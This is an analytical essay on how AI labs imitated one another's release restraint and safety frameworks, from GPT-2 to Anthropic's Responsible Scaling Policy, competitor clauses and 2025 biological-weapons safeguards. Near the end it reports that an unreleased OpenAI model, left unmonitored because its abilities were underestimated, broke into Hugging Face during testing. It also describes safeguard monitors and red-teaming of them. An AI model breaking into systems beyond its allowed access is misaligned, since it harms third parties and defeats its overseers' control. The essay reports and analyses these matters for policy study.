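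Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had also built a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. He had planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking with other researchers. In *Addendum*, Leahy (2019) admitted that the copy was poor. On one standard test, where lower is better, it scored 43.79 against GPT-2's 18.67, even though he had used at least as much hardware as OpenAI. He thought the copy was probably no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, but he also thought releasing it would undermine his case for caution.

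OpenAI kept withholding its full model for more than two months after the Brown release. In November it said it had wanted to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. By then the delay was a demonstration, since anyone could already download a model of that size.

Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said in 2019 that the staged release of GPT-2 was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, but that it might set a precedent. By 2024, a model of GPT-2's class cost around $20 to train (Willison, *GPT-2 five years later*, 2024). In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI now cites GPT-2 as an example of "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the release, objected to this account. He feared that it put the burden of proof on people with safety concerns, who would need overwhelming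 evidence of imminent danger before a lab would do anything except "keep shipping" (Fortune, 2025).

Brundage has a point, since a precaution can be reasonable even if the danger never appears, and OpenAI had said it was unsure. The stronger objection is that it made little sense to withhold a model that other groups could copy for $50,000, and OpenAI knew in February that others could copy it.

Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, sees GPT-2 as the start of a "scare, hype, release" routine that Anthropic has since repeated. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark all worked on the GPT-2 announcement and later co-founded Anthropic. Marcus takes this as evidence of a publicity method, but it also fits DiMaggio and Powell's normative process, in which professionals carry shared norms from one employer to the next.

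### Who followed OpenAI

In August 2019 OpenAI said that teams at the start-up Hugging Face and at the Allen Institute for AI with the University of Washington had already explicitly adopted an approach similar to its own. OpenAI had an interest in making this claim, but the details of some cases support it.

The Allen Institute and university team had announced Grover in May. They built it to write fake news so they could learn to detect it, and at first they withheld the largest version from the public while giving other researchers early access. There was an obvious reason for caution with Grover, whatever OpenAI had done. The team also argued for releasing such models, because the best detector of Grover's articles was Grover itself, with 92% accuracy, and they later published the largest version.

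The clearest imitator was AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up. When it announced its text generator that summer, it released only a 345-million-parameter version, which it described as "equivalent in size to the publicly released versions of Grover and GPT-2". Taking its limit from other labs' decisions was defensible, since a model no stronger than the public ones adds little danger, but it meant that AI21 did not need to find out how dangerous its own larger models were.

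Other companies copied less of OpenAI's example. Salesforce copied the deliberation over release but came to the opposite conclusion, and in September it published CTRL in full. At 1.6 billion parameters, the model was slightly larger than GPT-2. Salesforce included an analysis of the social effects of such models. Solaiman and colleagues say that its decision built on a project on publication norms at the Partnership on AI, an industry and civil-society group that OpenAI was also working with.

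That summer, NVIDIA used its Megatron-LM software to train a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as the original. It published the software but not the trained model, and set no date for releasing it. In its paper, NVIDIA described how to divide the training of a very large model among many chips, and did not give misuse or any other safety concern as a reason for withholding the model. Its decision attracted much less attention than OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2.

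Microsoft's DialoGPT, a chatbot model trained on Reddit conversations and announced in November 2019, tended to produce offensive replies. Microsoft published the trained model but left out the decoder, the code that turns its predictions into sentences, and wrote that "the onus of decoder implementation resides with the user". Decoders are standard software, and outside programmers soon supplied them, so the omission delayed very few people.

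Google was much stricter with Meena, a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot it described in January 2020. It said it was "not currently releasing an external research demo", citing the difficulty of making such models safe and unbiased. It also said it might share the model with researchers in the coming months, but it never did. Google developed the work into LaMDA, which most of the public could not use until Google opened its Bard chatbot in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

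Developers in these cases imitated different things, from a size limit to a review process, rather than all copying one OpenAI measure. The wider trend toward restriction is clearer. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) plotted the release of prominent models from 2018 to 2022 and found that developers restricted language models more often after GPT-2. Models with fewer than six billion parameters tended to stay open, while large companies closed most of the stronger ones. Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 before moving to Hugging Face, attributed only part of this to safety and noted that developers may also withhold training details and code because of competition or intellectual property. As models became more expensive to build and more valuable, companies would have had reason to close them even without concerns about fake news.

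### Images and voices

From 2022, the same question arose about programs that generate images from text, and soon afterwards about programs that imitate a person's voice from a short recording.

| Generator | Reason the lab gave | Product planned? | What the lab did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 (OpenAI, April 2022) | To study its limits with "a select group of users" | Probably; OpenAI opened a waiting list | Paid beta in July, open to everyone in September |
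| Imagen (Google, May 2022) | "potential risks of misuse" | None announced | Offered later versions to cloud customers from 2023 |
| Parti (Google, June 2022) | No release "without further safeguards in place" | None announced | Never released it |
| Voicebox (Meta, June 2023) | "potential risks of misuse" | None announced | Put a demo of a successor, Audiobox, online within months |
| Voice Engine (OpenAI, March 2024) | "the potential for synthetic voice misuse" | Already in use for preset voices | Still limited voice cloning to selected partners a year later |
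| VALL-E 2 (Microsoft, June 2024) | Risk of "impersonating a specific speaker" | "no plans" | Did not release it |

The wording does little to show who copied whom. Google and Meta used the same phrase about misuse a year apart, but anybody might use it. The timing suggests a common cause at least as much as imitation, because Google described Imagen only seven weeks after OpenAI showed DALL-E 2, and both companies had just become able to make convincing fake pictures. Google also had a reason to withhold Imagen in particular, because it had trained the model partly on unfiltered web material, including pornography and racist slurs. And Google had already kept Meena private, so it did not need OpenAI's example.

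None of this kept image generators from the public for long. In August 2022 Stability AI, a London start-up, offered its Stable Diffusion model only on hosted servers at first, planning to publish the model itself later. Solaiman reports that the model leaked 12 days later. Stability AI officially published it the same month, and anyone with a good graphics card could then make pictures at home without a company's filters.

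OpenAI dropped the waiting list for DALL-E 2 about five weeks later. It said it had improved its filters, which was a legitimate reason to widen access, but it was also watching Stability AI closely. On 1 October 2022 Altman emailed OpenAI's board to propose releasing a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, and to do so "before Stability or someone else does". Willison (2026) quotes the email, which became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Altman expected the release to discourage others from publishing similarly capable models and to make it harder for new competitors to raise money. The email concerns a different kind of model, so it can't show why OpenAI opened DALL-E 2, but it shows that OpenAI considered its rivals' plans when deciding what to release. It also shows that competition can lead a lab to give a model away as well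 as to withhold one.

The start-up ElevenLabs had been selling voice cloning since early 2023, before Meta announced that it would keep Voicebox private. Meta's decision and Microsoft's later decision to withhold VALL-E 2 therefore only somewhat reduced the number of tools available to fraudsters. In August 2025 Microsoft openly published a different speech model, VibeVoice, despite its earlier worry about voice models. That worry seems to have been justified, since within weeks Microsoft disabled the code because people were using it in ways the company had not intended.

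### Restraint without a product to lose

Most of these decisions required little sacrifice from the labs. In 2019 OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 and no customers waiting for one. It lost some goodwill among researchers and gained worldwide publicity. Google did not sell an image generator in early 2022, Meta made its money from advertising, and Microsoft described VALL-E 2 as "purely a research project". A careless lab could have made the same decisions without giving up much, so these announcements are weak evidence that the labs were careful.

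Labs also restricted models longest when they had no product to sell. OpenAI restricted DALL-E 2, which it could sell, for less than six months. Google has never released Parti. Google also kept Meena and its successor from general release for three years, until ChatGPT threatened its search business, and then released a chatbot within months.

The safety reasons may still have been sincere, because a sincere lab should also withhold models mainly when it gives up little by doing so. Suppose a lab thinks a release would do 2 units of harm. It should withhold the model if the release would bring 1 unit of benefit to the lab and its users, and publish if it would bring 10. An insincere lab that ignores the harm might make the same announcements, because it gives up almost nothing in the first case and would release in the second anyway. Only a decision that requires a lab to give up something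 substantial can help to distinguish the two.

Voice Engine is the best candidate for a case where withholding a generator meant giving up sales. OpenAI developed it in late 2022, and it could imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. By the time OpenAI described it in March 2024, ElevenLabs was already selling voice cloning. OpenAI gave voice cloning only to a small group of partners, who had to obtain the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. A year later it still had not released the tool to the public, so it had presumably given up sales to a competitor. This loss was limited, though, because OpenAI kept selling preset voices made with the same technology.

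Withholding Meena may have hurt Google more, though the company could not have known this in 2020. Daniel De Freitas, who led the work, left the following year and co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. OpenAI then established the market for general chatbots with ChatGPT, a kind of product that Google could have launched first.

Outsiders could check very little of this. GPT-2 got the most outside scrutiny, because researchers at four institutions studied the full model and some of their findings appeared in OpenAI's reports, although OpenAI chose the partners and negotiated the terms. For Imagen, Parti and Voicebox, the public had mainly the labs' papers and hand-picked samples, so nobody outside could confirm that the models were as dangerous or as good as the labs said. Solaiman warned that such samples can mislead, for instance when a company shows only animals or human silhouettes,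 which doesn't show how its model portrays people.

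## How Anthropic's 2023 safety policy was copied, scored and loosened

In these earlier cases the labs usually decided about one model at a time, after building it, so outsiders had no promise to hold them to. On 19 September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous and what Anthropic would do before training or releasing such a model. Williams and Freund, of the London research group GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), describe it in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* as the first *safety framework* of its kind and count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar.

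### If-then promises

Anthropic's policy consisted of conditional promises. The company would test its models for dangerous abilities, and if one crossed a *capability threshold*, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, it would have to introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level. Level 3 required stronger protection than level 2 against both misuse and theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. Anthropic defined levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

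The policy also implied that if a model was about to cross a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to pause until they were. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. Williams and Freund treat this as a commitment to pause, but note that people disagree about how strong it ever was, partly because Anthropic had put an exception in a footnote.

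In July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and three other companies had already promised the White House to test their models for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers and for hacking ability, among other things. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, found those promises vaguely worded. The promises also didn't specify which test results should lead a company to hold back a model. Anthropic's policy went further by tying particular results to particular safeguards.

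### Anthropic hoped for imitators

When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy, it said it had wanted the first to start a race to the top. It had hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become an industry standard or shape the law. It had also hoped the thresholds would create agreement about risk. When one of its models crossed a threshold, Anthropic planned to show its evidence to other companies and governments and urge them to act too. It expected to need their help at the highest levels, where it probably could not carry out the safeguards alone.

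Holden Karnofsky had similar hopes. He worked with the evaluation group METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea, and later led the writing of version 3 at Anthropic. He thought governments would find it easier to require a safeguard that several labs already used. He did not count a voluntary pause across the industry among the main goals, though many people assumed he wanted the policies to bring one about.

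OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's policy. Anthropic now says that both companies adopted broadly similar frameworks "within a few months", which is a fair description of OpenAI's timing but understates how long Google DeepMind took.

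OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted the same basic structure as Anthropic, in which a dangerous ability triggers a safeguard, but used their own labels. OpenAI rates models as High or Critical in several "tracked categories", while Google DeepMind has "critical capability levels". Some details are also similar. Google DeepMind's version of February 2025 set a threshold at roughly doubling the 2020–2024 pace of AI research, and Anthropic's equivalent is met by a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The labs may have read each other's policies, though doubling is also an obvious choice.

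Williams and Freund write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. That is probably right, but it is harder to tell who copied whom if METR pitched the idea to several labs, because they could have produced similar frameworks by taking the same advice. OpenAI is the best example of voluntary copying, since it had no deadline to meet. Google DeepMind, by contrast, published its framework four days before a summit in Seoul where governments got companies to promise to write such frameworks.

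### Deadlines and laws

At the Seoul summit, companies from several countries agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The deadline clearly had an effect. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published their first frameworks that February, Amazon on the day the Paris summit opened, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a draft the same month. By October 2025 thirteen organisations had a framework, including Nvidia, Shanghai AI Lab and the South Korean company Naver, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025).

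These later adopters may have admired Anthropic's policy, but they had also promised governments that they would publish a safety framework. In DiMaggio and Powell's terms this was mild coercion, because companies faced no penalty for breaking the promise. Six companies that had made it, including Mistral AI, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, had still not published a framework when Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the field for SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management.

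Governments have since begun to require frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one, New York's RAISE Act has a similar requirement, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice must supply one to the EU's AI Office. A company that publishes its first framework now may just be obeying the law. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties, and it still calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 and says that most risk management in the industry remains voluntary.

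### Similar structures, different decision-makers

The four frameworks below are the versions in force at the end of 2025.

| Framework | What triggers action | What has to follow | Who decides | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | Thresholds for weapons and automated AI research | The matching AI Safety Level | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, who report to the board and a separate trust | Roughly yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures |
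| OpenAI (April 2025) | High or Critical ability in a tracked category | Safeguards that minimise the risk of severe harm | Company leaders, with advice from a safety group; the board can reverse them | Outside tests of safeguards if OpenAI thinks them necessary |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Critical levels for weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research | Recommended security levels and a written safety case | An "appropriate governance function" | Optional advice from outside experts |
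| Meta (February 2025) | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | A halt to development if Meta cannot reduce a critical risk | A leadership team | Outside experts "where relevant" |

In all four cases the company itself decides whether its model is safe enough. Of the twelve companies in the SaferAI study, only Anthropic described in detail an executive with specific responsibility for the framework. OpenAI gave its board the clearest power to overrule management.

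Outside review was the weakest part. Anthropic's yearly check covered whether the company had followed its own procedures, but not whether the results were safe. The chemical industry's auditors had the same limitation. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

### Two attempts to keep score

Stelling and colleagues compared the frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They wrote 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A company scored higher for writing that it "will" do something than for writing that it "may consider" it. Anthropic's overall score of 34% is the average of 26% for identifying risks, 21% for analysing them, 41% for treating them and 49% for governance.

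That was the highest score. OpenAI got 33%, the Emirati company G42 24%, Meta 21%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 16%. Cohere, a Canadian company, came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company combining the best passage on each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks would score 54%. That is three times the median, so most of these companies could improve their frameworks a great deal by copying more from each other.

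The three companies that published safety policies before the Seoul summit scored 29% on average, and the nine that published later averaged 16%. This resembles what Westphal and Zajac found for executive pay plans, which early adopters tended to take more seriously. But the pattern depends on Anthropic and OpenAI, since Google DeepMind scored below two of the later companies. Several of the later companies also build less capable models, so they have less to guard against.

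The rankings deserve some caution. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, then ranked it third. Another rater, AI Lab Watch, also counts work such as published safety research, and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%. SaferAIScored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 in February 2026, so Anthropic's lead may be out of date.

Wang and colleagues tried to measure the companies' conduct. They divided the eight White House commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. For each of the 16 companies that eventually signed, they looked for evidence that the company itself had made public by the end of 2024. Two people separately scored all 480 answers and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest.

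OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points, or 83%. Anthropic got 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Meta and Amazon 67% each. The average was 53%. Apple, which did not sign until July 2024, got 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where eleven of them scored zero and the average was 17%.

Some points were easy to earn. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

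The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, a high score does not show that signing changed anything. Studies of Responsible Care had the same problem, but they could at least compare members with non-members.

### What the scores miss

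Both studies relied on what companies had published, so a company that guards its weights well but doesn't disclose it gets zero from Wang and colleagues. The SaferAI ratings also reward a company for having a process, whether or not the process is any good. A lab could set a capability threshold so high that a dangerous model would fall below it, and still score well for having defined one. Bromley and Powell called this gap means–ends decoupling.

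A company can also score points for a promise it doesn't keep. xAI promised in its draft framework to share the results of its evaluations, but in July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without a model card. (A model card, which some labs call a *system card*, describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards.) The draft also set specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on hacking tests. xAI removed those thresholds from the final framework, which it published in August.

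xAI may have decided that it had set the thresholds badly, but it gave no clear explanation. The final version was weaker in other respects too. In February xAI had committed itself to having outsiders attack its safeguards to test them, and to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August it wrote only that it "may" give outside testers fuller versions of its publications and "may notify" law enforcement.

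Google DeepMind made similar changes in September 2025. It had said it would update its safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough, as it learned more, but now said it might do so "if deemed necessary". It removed the figure for how much a model would have to speed up AI research, and it replaced the names of three internal councils with the "appropriate governance function" in the table above. Stelling and colleagues lowered both companies' scores but pointed out that a company can simplify a public document while strengthening what it does internally. Outsiders can't tell whether this has happened unless the company explains its changes.

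### From an emergency footnote to a competitor clause

Anthropic's first policy had a narrow exception. The company might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that it would soon cause a global catastrophe, and Anthropic's own AI could help prevent it. It would do so only in consultation with government authorities.

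In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a *competitor clause*, which let it lower its own requirements if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The exception no longer required a bad actor or an emergency. Anthropic could lower its requirements in this case because it would be adding only a little to the total risk. If it did, it promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

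Williams and colleagues found language in six companies' frameworks that measures risk, openly or by implication, against what others have already released.

| Company | First appeared | How other companies' models matter |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if a rival crosses a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of safeguards "may depend" on whether others adopt similar ones |
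| Meta | February 2025 | A model is critical only if the catastrophe would not happen without it |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including freely downloadable models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It counts only material help beyond public research and existing tools |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones |

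OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the rival. The entries for Microsoft and Amazon are much weaker evidence of a competitor clause, because comparing a model with what is already available is an ordinary way to estimate the harm it could add.

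When Google DeepMind made the change is debatable. Stelling and colleagues date it to the September 2025 version of its policy, which they say was the first to formally allow comparisons with competitors to justify a release. Williams and colleagues point to the line about similar protocols in the February version, which made Google DeepMind's effort conditional on other companies but did not mention releases.

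Anthropic, which had set out to start a race to the top, was the first to add a general exit clause to its safety policy. Its two closest rivals had similar clauses within about six months. They may have taken the idea from Anthropic, but all three companies faced much the same competition, which could also explain the clauses. METR had also suggested from the start that labs leave themselves a way out in case less cautious developers rushed ahead.

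The case for a competitor clause is that a lab protects nobody by guarding its own dangerous model if another is already available to anyone. Williams and colleagues think this is true less often than it seems. For a biological attack, it is true only if the attacker knows about the unguarded model, can switch to it easily, and gains nothing from using the two together. Other harms grow with the number of users, so a second chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice will hurt more people. For loss of control over a model, they suggest imagining that each unguarded model has a 1% chance of causing disaster, in which case a second one nearly doubles the danger.

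The lab would also have to judge a rival's model from outside, when labs have trouble judging their own. Anthropic could not say for certain in 2025 whether its Claude Opus 4 had crossed a threshold. Small increases in risk can also compound. If each new model were 5% riskier than the riskiest one on the market, a margin every lab considered negligible, the riskiest model would be 63% more dangerous after ten releases. Williams and colleagues remark that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to let it lower its safety standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

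### The pause disappears

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic published version 3 of its policy, which separated the measures it would take regardless of what its rivals did from those it recommended for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the level 3 safeguards, first activated in May 2025, as its own commitment. Protecting model weights from theft by hostile states, previously a future obligation for Anthropic, became an industry-wide recommendation. The new version also removed the language that implied a pause.

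Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's old policy began with strict future safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals did less. The new policy begins with more modest safeguards, and Anthropic will add to them if its rivals do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic, which had wanted others to copy its safeguards, also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works better and costs about the same.

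Anthropic's main defence was that no company can solve the problem alone, because the danger depends on what all developers do. It argued that if it paused development to build safeguards while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead and Anthropic would be unable to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument depends on whether a pause by Anthropic alone would raise or lower the risk of a catastrophe, which nobody can measure. Suppose the risk is 5% if no lab pauses and 1% if they all do. Pausing alone would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk to 4%, but harmful if it raised the risk to 6% by letting careless labs take the lead. Anthropic believes the risk would rise. That may be correct, but Anthropic also loses no sales by acting on this belief, so outsiders have good reason to ask for evidence.

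Anthropic had better evidence for another complaint, that the thresholds had turned out to be blurred. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing these tests did not show that they were dangerous either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but evidence like this would not persuade them. Anthropic also quoted the research organisation RAND, which considers the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible".

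The old policy had another flaw, because a strict promise can make a lab less honest about tests it runs itself. Williams and Freund think the policy created a perverse incentive. Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, because it would then have to pay for very expensive safeguards or stop. Karnofsky said he had felt this pressure, though he did not think it had led Anthropic to make any unreasonable judgements.

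Williams and Freund disliked version 3 at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought it was better to admit a limit than to leave in place a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to honour. But they argued that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and would probably have drawn public attention. They expected a much weaker reaction if Anthropic instead publishes a report that calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also criticised Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding, and thought it should be campaigning harder for regulation if, as its argument implies, only regulation can solve the problem.

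Anthropic deserves credit for explaining itself, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge, since xAI and Google DeepMind had weakened their frameworks with much less explanation. But Anthropic did not mention the pause in its announcement. Readers had to learn about it from the policy itself or from Karnofsky. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from implied pauses "the biggest change" in the new version.

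Anthropic's implied promise to pause lasted 29 months. During that time, Anthropic introduced the level 3 safeguards that its policy required, which it says it could do at "reasonable costs". It withdrew the promise before any model reached the higher levels, where keeping it would have become expensive. Announcing the withdrawal early was more honest than waiting until the last moment, but it also means that the promise was never tested under the conditions Anthropic had made it for.

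### Risk Reports, and what rivals did next

Anthropic offered more disclosure in place of the pause. It now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of non-binding safety goals that it will publicly grade itself on. One goal is to find a way of attacking its own systems that beats the combined efforts of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. Every three to six months it also publishes a Risk Report, which covers its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. Unlike a system card, a Risk Report has to estimate the overall danger and explain why Anthropic went ahead.

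Anthropic still sets the goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out of the public version. It must bring in an outside reviewer only if a model is extremely capable and the report is heavily redacted, although it said it was already testing outside review. Karnofsky hoped rivals would feel pressure to match the quality of the reports. He had become less confident that competition over the wording of policies would do much good.

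Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without disclosing more in return. xAI and Google DeepMind had already loosened theirs the previous summer and autumn, so Anthropic's revision cannot have caused those changes.

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI did this because one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, seemed to be approaching the Critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives the same two reasons for its new safeguards.

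Neither reason concerns Anthropic's revision, and the measures that came with the announcement were stricter than before. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. It now requires monitoring of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, which takes about 20% more computing power. A lab that only wanted to look careful could have chosen a less demanding measure. OpenAI also kept using its existing thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model and said that this called for stronger safeguards.

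It is not entirely clear who at OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in as structured a way as Anthropic did in its Risk Reports. If rivals later produce similar reports, it will be hard to tell whether they are copying Anthropic or complying with the law, because California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice require companies to give regulators much of the same information.

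## The biological-weapons safeguards of 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and applied its level 3 safeguards for the first time, before it knew whether the model needed them. Over the next three months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI each described safeguards against biological weapons for their most capable models, and two of them gave reasons much like Anthropic's. OpenAI had already published its own warning about this danger in February, so the similarities may not be due to copying.

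### Acting before the tests were conclusive

Anthropic's threshold concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic also had to apply Level 3 if it could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it was still evaluating the model and might return to the old safeguards if they proved sufficient.

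OpenAI followed on 17 July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and carry out tasks for a user. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had rated High for biological risk. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI called the improvement over its earlier models incremental, but argued that several small improvements can together take a model across a threshold.

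Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on 1 August. According to the company's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), eight internal and seven outside experts had tested how much the model would help an attacker. They thought it would help substantially more than searching the web with some parts of an attack. Google DeepMind treated this as an early warning and said it needed more study to decide whether the model had crossed the threshold.

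xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) on 20 August, more than a month after releasing the model.

| Lab and model | What the lab said about the danger | Why it added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | It "could not rule out the need" for level 3 | "a precautionary measure" |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | It had no "definitive evidence" of the danger | "a precautionary approach" |
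| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | It "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the threshold | "a precautionary approach" |
| xAI, Grok 4 | The model had "expert-level biology capabilities" | Those capabilities; with safeguards, it called the overall risk low |

Google DeepMind's explanation combines a phrase from Anthropic's with one from OpenAI's. But both phrases are common, and Google DeepMind had already used one of them, "cannot rule out", in its February 2025 framework to define the point at which a model might undermine human control.

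xAI did not echo the others. It expressed no doubt about Grok 4's knowledge of biology, reporting that the model scored between 60% and 71% on a test of virology laboratory problems on which human experts averaged 22%. But it added that a high score did not necessarily mean a higher risk.

### What OpenAI had published before May

On 25 February 2025 OpenAI published a system card for *Deep research*, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI said several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats. It expected them to cross that threshold "in the near future" and was investing more in safeguards. Anthropic gave a similar warning about its future models when it launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 the same week. Neither lab is likely to have copied the other's forecast in so short a time.

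OpenAI repeated the forecast on 16 April in its system card for the o3 and o4-mini models. By then, it had also deployed a monitor that could block dangerous answers about biology and chemistry (OpenAI, 2025). Testers spent about a thousand hours trying to get dangerous answers and flagged 309 unsafe conversations. In a simulation, the monitor missed four of them. OpenAI was therefore running one of the main safeguards five weeks before Anthropic activated level 3.

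OpenAI gave its fullest public warning on 18 June in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), where it said it expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported this warning alongside Anthropic's precautions from the previous month. Someone who read only the news from May and June could easily have concluded that OpenAI was following Anthropic.

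The earlier documents are strong evidence of a common cause, but they don't rule out some imitation. Anthropic had published its research on filters of this kind in January, so OpenAI could have learned from it. The timing of the High rating is also harder to explain by capability alone. OpenAI had placed o3 just below the threshold in April. SecureBio, a biosecurity group that tested ChatGPT agent, found it better than o3 on tasks that depended on searching many sources, but about as capable on tasks that gained little from searching. SecureBio thought the improvement gave it some new abilities useful to an attacker. That may have been enough to change the rating, but Anthropic's decision to act without proof may also have made it easier for OpenAI to do the same.

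Shared advisers could explain some of the similarity too. SecureBio also advised Anthropic on how an attacker might use a model, and Google DeepMind and xAI used versions of SecureBio's virology test. Anthropic consulted other experts at a meeting organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Shared advice of this kind is close to DiMaggio and Powell's normative process.

There is less evidence about when Google DeepMind and xAI began work. Google DeepMind's threshold for this danger and the matching security level came from its February framework, so those parts of its response predated Anthropic's activation. xAI described its filters last, but it may have built them earlier.

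### The safeguards compared

| Safeguard | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters | On prompts and answers | On prompts, the agent's use of tools, and answers | Measures to prevent dangerous answers, with few details | On prompts about biological and chemical weapons |
| Account controls | Exemptions for vetted users, with monitoring | Bans, and reports to police in extreme cases | Human review; can disable accounts | None described |
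| Protection of weights | More than 100 new controls | Access limits and monitoring, among others | The second of five levels on a scale devised by RAND | Claims protection from motivated attackers other than states |
| Bug bounty | Yes | Yes, for selected researchers | None described | None described |
| Outside testing of biology safeguards | Bug-bounty researchers | Two government institutes and FAR.AI, among others | Not clearly described | None described |

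Anthropic's filters are separate AI models that scan a conversation as it happens and block a narrow range of harmful information. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of permitted and prohibited requests, and at first they covered only biological weapons. OpenAI's system has two stages: a fast filter flags anything about biology, and a slower reasoning model then determines whether the user may see the answer.

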